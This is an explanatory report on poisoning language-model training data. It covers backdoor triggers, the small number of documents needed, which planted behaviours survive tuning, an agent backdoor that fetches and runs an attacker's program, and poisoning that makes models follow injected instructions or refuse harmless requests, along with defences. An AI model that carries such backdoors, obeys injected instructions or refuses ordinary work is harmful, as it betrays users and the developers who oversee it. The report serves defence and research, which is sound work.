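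In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. They judged that 1,064 (89%) revealed their prompts, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% by platform. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction not to reveal them.

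The researchers could not compare most outputs with the real prompts. Unless a developer confirmed a leak, they counted it only if at least seven of ten attempts produced consistent content and two reviewers agreed. A model could still make up the same plausible prompt several times, so the count may include some false positives.

About 1.6% of the leaking applications exposed credentials, such as the key to a paid mapping service. Developers can avoid this by keeping credentials in ordinary software that the model cannot read. For the rest of the prompt, Yang and colleagues found that added instructions gave limited protection, while screening the output worked better but made the applications less useful.

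### Protecting the data or screening the output

The most direct defence against memorisation is to remove text before pretraining. As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. From one Books3 book that they tested in detail, the model could reproduce only widely copied quotations, including passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Removing one source therefore works for text that appears only there, but developers have to find every copy of text that also appears elsewhere.

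Deduplication, which removes repeated copies from the training data, should reduce memorisation because models memorise repeated text more often. Nasr and colleagues found little benefit when they compared two Pythia models with versions trained on deduplicated data. The estimated total of extractable text fell by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one. The share of copied output rose slightly, from 0.453% to 0.578% for the smaller model and from 0.548% to 0.596% for the larger one. They attribute the small benefit to coarse deduplication, which can leave the same passage in many otherwise different documents. The result is therefore not evidence against more thorough methods.

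Developers have to apply both defences before pretraining, and both protect the base model as well as every tuned version. Refusal training and output filters can be added later and cost far less than training a new model. A filter can block a copied passage even when a jailbreak has overcome the model's refusal, but only if it detects the passage. Ahmed and colleagues got long texts past the safeguards of all four commercial systems. Filters can't protect a model with public weights, so its developer has to remove private text from the training data before pretraining.

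## Poisoned data before and during instruction tuning

Attackers can also plant passages in pretraining text. They usually do this kind of poisoning to create a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters, appears in its input.

Outsiders can poison a base model mainly through its pretraining text, most of which developers gather from the public web. An instruction-tuned model inherits anything planted in that text. Its developer then trains it on demonstrations, preference data and sometimes user feedback, and an attacker who can contribute to any of these can poison the model at this stage too.

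In experiments, tuning on clean data removed some behaviours planted during pretraining but left others in place. One backdoor had little effect until tuning taught the model the chat format.

### Getting text into a pretraining collection

Anyone can publish a web page or edit Wikipedia, and pretraining collections are far too large for people to read. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an attacker could control just under 0.3% of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of that data, and Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the snapshots that developers download (0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028).

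This is an estimate of opportunity, not evidence that anyone has done it. But an edit that reaches a snapshot stays there even if a volunteer soon reverts the page.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had usually measured the percentage, which implied that larger models should be safer because they train on more data. For example, 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, which is a lot for one attacker to publish. The collaboration included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

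They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each setup three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise continue text normally.

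To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text of T tokens is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) ∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were on average as unpredictable as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The researchers compared the perplexity of continuations with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

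If N poisoned documents contain ℓ tokens each and the model has P parameters, the poisoned share of the training data is:

share = Nℓ / 20P

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents still worked. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

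A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour needs more examples, and later results for agents suggest that it does. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues measured base models, whereas most people use tuned ones.

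The researchers chose gibberish partly because it can already be measured in a base model. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is much harder to measure at this stage, because a base model often continues such requests with or without the trigger. Testing for compliance becomes meaningful only after the model has been trained to refuse.

### Which planted behaviours survive tuning

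Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then tuned each model on clean demonstrations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table lists the four behaviours they tried to plant, each in separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
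| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, and in larger models leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe responses |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted, as a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The researchers also tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. With 0.001% of the data poisoned (a million tokens out of 100 billion), the attack still worked after tuning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

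The fourth attack has no trigger, so it could affect every user who asks the relevant question. But the evidence for it is less direct, because the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to two prepared answers, such as one preferring HP printers and one preferring Epson. They did not count how often the model recommended the wrong product in its own words.

Tuning did not completely erase the attack on refusals either. When the trigger was present, the model's responses often became incoherent, while an unpoisoned model's did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour. They contrast the result with experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them. An attacker who can only publish web pages has less control than one who can fine-tune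 the model.

Safety tuning may also have weakened this backdoor because it trains directly on harmful requests. Clean tuning data contains many examples of declining such requests, but probably none of how to respond to a trigger meant to make the model repeat the prompt. The experiment did not test this explanation.

It is doubtful that the smaller doses in Souly and colleagues' study would survive instruction tuning. They write in the main text that they did not assess realistic tuning, and they report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through the later training they tried. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different doses and poisoned documents. But the figure of 250 documents applies to compromising a base model and shouldn't be quoted for a finished chatbot.

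### A planted command in a tuned agent

By October 2026 there was evidence that poisoned pretraining data can also control what an agent does. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line, training it first on demonstrations, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

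The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, as in a prompt injection. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request without any action by the attacker.

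The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command after all three stages of clean tuning. It covers the more effective of the two kinds of poison tested.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command gives much higher numbers than counting single attempts, so 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent ran the command nine times out of ten. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command on each attempt, the measure would equal 1 − (1 − p)³², and 92.7% would correspond to a p of about 8%. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times. It is also a fair measure for an attacker who needs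 to compromise one machine once.

All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text, so the increase with size was not caused by more poisoned data. But models of 4 billion parameters are small, and extending the trend to the largest commercial models would be a guess. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt extraction, but they found no clear pattern with size for their other attacks.

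Straight after pretraining, the backdoor rarely worked, because the base model had not yet learned the format the researchers tested it in. After training on clean demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 92.0% of prompts with the file path. The rate was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the base model in this format could have concluded that it was nearly safe, and clean tuning would then have made the backdoor usable.

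Ordinary tests would not have found the backdoor in the tuned model either. The poisoned models never produced the command in response to a standard set of command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from their own test prompts. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

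Smaller doses had much less effect. With the rare string, a single 4-billion-parameter model gave the command for 20.0% of prompts at a dose of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The difference between the last two figures, about 8 and 14 prompts out of roughly 1,000, is probably due to chance. The lowest dose still contained 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish. A planted action that has to survive tuning therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

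Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that pretraining poison survives tuning, but that paper's appendix reports the opposite. Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for the claim. It doesn't show how midtraining would affect such a backdoor, because their models went straight from pretraining to tuning.

### Filtering pretraining text

Developers already filter web text for quality, duplicates and offensive language, and some of these filters would catch crude poison. Random characters have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter could remove them, and a toxicity filter may remove dialogues in which an assistant gives harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues expect the poison for prompt extraction and false beliefs to pass most filters, because it is ordinary English. Developers also tend to filter some sources less strictly than others. OLMo's developers, for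 example, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

Filtering is even harder because an attack needs so few documents. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker publishes 2,500. A filter that removes 90% of them performs well by normal standards, but it leaves 250, so the attack still works.

Developers can prefer sources with identifiable authors and give anonymous pages less weight, though this makes the training data smaller and less varied. If they also record the origin of each document, they can find and remove related material when a source turns out to be hostile. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors of their own during large training runs and check whether the backdoors survive. This would measure how vulnerable a particular training process is at a scale that outside researchers cannot afford.

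### Poisoned demonstrations

Instruction tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so each one has more influence. An early study of this weakness, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu and colleagues, 2023), introduced an automated attack called AutoPoison. The researchers tuned OPT base models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 public examples, of which they had poisoned 1% to 10%.

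The poisoning was meant either to make the model mention a brand, McDonald's, in answers to unrelated questions or to make it refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. The poisoned responses were grammatical and related to the question, so someone checking them one at a time would have had little reason to suspect them.

Both attacks changed the models' behaviour on a separate set of human-written instructions. One model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies, and another declined to name the largest US state on the grounds that it could not browse the internet. Mentions of the brand rose with the share of poisoned data, and larger OPT models were more susceptible. Llama 2 7B, a newer model, was less susceptible than OPT 6.7B or the first Llama when the poisoned share was 5% or less.

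Shu and colleagues report that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, but one of these tests, MMLU, could hardly have shown any damage. OPT 1.3B scored 25.4% on it before poisoning, and random guessing on its four-option questions gives 25%. The similar MMLU scores are therefore weaker evidence that the attack is hard to notice than the poisoned models' fluent answers are.

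The number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data at this stage too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. A company therefore can't counteract poisoned demonstrations by adding many clean ones.

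### Poisoned preferences and prompt injection

Poisoned training data can also make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted training examples that made tuned models more likely to follow instructions injected into the data they process. StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore such instructions. The poisoning needs no fixed trigger, because it makes the model more vulnerable to injections in general.

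The researchers took four open models that their developers had already tuned and gave each a further round of preference training on 1,000 examples from a public dataset plus 100 poisoned ones. They then tested every combination of seven ordinary tasks, such as summarising text or detecting spam, with one as the developer's request and another as the injected request.

Their stricter score requires the model to do the injected task correctly and leave the developer's task undone. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for tasks such as summarising. The table shows this score after further training on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences.

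| Model | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Part of the increase comes from models that did both the injected task and the original one before the poisoning. When Shao and colleagues counted every injected task completed correctly, even if the model also did the original task, Llama 3's score rose only from 0.55 to 0.66. The poison made the model somewhat more likely to do the injected task and much more likely to abandon the original one. In an application that is supposed to return a summary, the second change may be easier to notice.

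Poisoned demonstrations had a similar effect on GPT-4o mini, which the researchers fine-tuned through Microsoft's cloud service. The model's score on the stricter measure rose from 0.40 to 0.60 on the same dataset. On general benchmarks, the poisoned open models mostly scored within two percentage points of the clean ones. Llama 3, for example, scored 63.4% on MMLU after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training.

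An attacker could reach this stage by publishing a dataset that a developer later uses, or by working as one of the people who write and rate responses. Shao and colleagues also describe users giving dishonest feedback on a chatbot's answers, but did not test this route. Its success would depend on how a company selects and checks feedback before training on it.

### Checking the tuning data

Tuning sets, unlike pretraining sets, are small enough for people to inspect. A company can limit who contributes, record who wrote or rated each example and have a second person review a sample. Reviewers should look for patterns across many examples, since 500 responses that mention the same restaurant would be suspicious even if each one looked normal by itself. Limiting how much user feedback one account can contribute would make it harder for a single attacker to supply enough examples to poison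 the model.

Detecting the damage afterwards is less reliable. Shao and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector that examines inputs while a model is in use, and set it to wrongly flag 5% of inputs without an injection. On a model with poisoned preference data, it caught 98% of inputs that used the strongest kind of injection but only 16% of those that used the plainest. On a model with poisoned demonstrations, it caught 25% of the strongest and none of the plainest. It also flagged 81% of the strongest injections on the original, unpoisoned Llama 3, so a flagged input is weak evidence that someone has poisoned the model. A second detector, which scans the whole model for a backdoor, was also of limited use.

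*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting each training example into a harmless version before the model learns from it. It argues for prevention on the grounds that no one yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor that a model has learned during fine-tuning. Clean training is a partial exception, since it slowly weakened the backdoor in the Pythia experiment, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell when the backdoor is gone.

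### Comparing the stages

The studies planted different behaviours, so their counts are not directly comparable. The studies do show how the attacker's position differs between stages.

| | Pretraining text | Demonstrations | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to publish or edit public text that a developer collects | A role in writing the data, or a dataset the developer adopts | The same, or possibly an account that can give feedback |
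| Poisoned examples in the tests | 250 for gibberish in a base model; 2,500 to about 500,000 for an agent's command | 520 to 5,200 among 52,000 | 100 added to 1,000 |
| Effect | Passes to every model built on the base model, unless tuning removes it | Changes the tuned model's answers directly | Can make the tuned model easier to hijack |
| Chance of detection | Low, because nobody can read the whole collection | Higher if people review the data, low from benchmark scores | Higher if people review the data, low from benchmark scores |

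An attacker who can only publish web pages must get poisoned data past the developer's filters, and the planted behaviour must then survive tuning. An attacker inside the tuning process has neither problem, but few people have that access. Using a base model avoids the insider attack, but a developer who adapts the model for a product usually reintroduces tuning data, even for a single-task model like Jatmo.

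### Choosing and testing a checkpoint

Most organisations download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and tune or run it instead of pretraining their own model. They inherit the effects of any poisoned training data, along with any changes someone made to the file afterwards.

The safest source for a model is its original developer. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can confirm that the download is identical to the published version, but not that the training data was clean. It also doesn't help with third-party compressed or retrained copies, because their files differ from the original by design. Anyone using such a copy has to either trust whoever made it or repeat the compression or retraining on the original. A tuned model's record should list the base checkpoint, every dataset used since and each dataset's supplier.

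Tests should cover both the base and the tuned versions, since each can show problems that don't appear in the other. Before tuning, a planted command may not appear because the model doesn't know the chat format, and a backdoor meant to bypass refusals has no refusals to bypass. After tuning, a planted behaviour may be gone from ordinary conversation but remain in the base version that the developer also releases. Testing after each stage, in the finished product's prompt format, also helps show where a problem entered.

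Such tests work best for changes that need no trigger, such as a preference for one brand, and only if the tester asks the right questions. They can easily miss a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting an agent's permissions, as the NCSC does for prompt injection, and having separate software block unfamiliar commands or ask a person to approve them. In their attack, the trigger could be an ordinary file path, which a filter could not remove without making the agent less useful. But the agent still had to run a command that downloaded a program from an unknown server.
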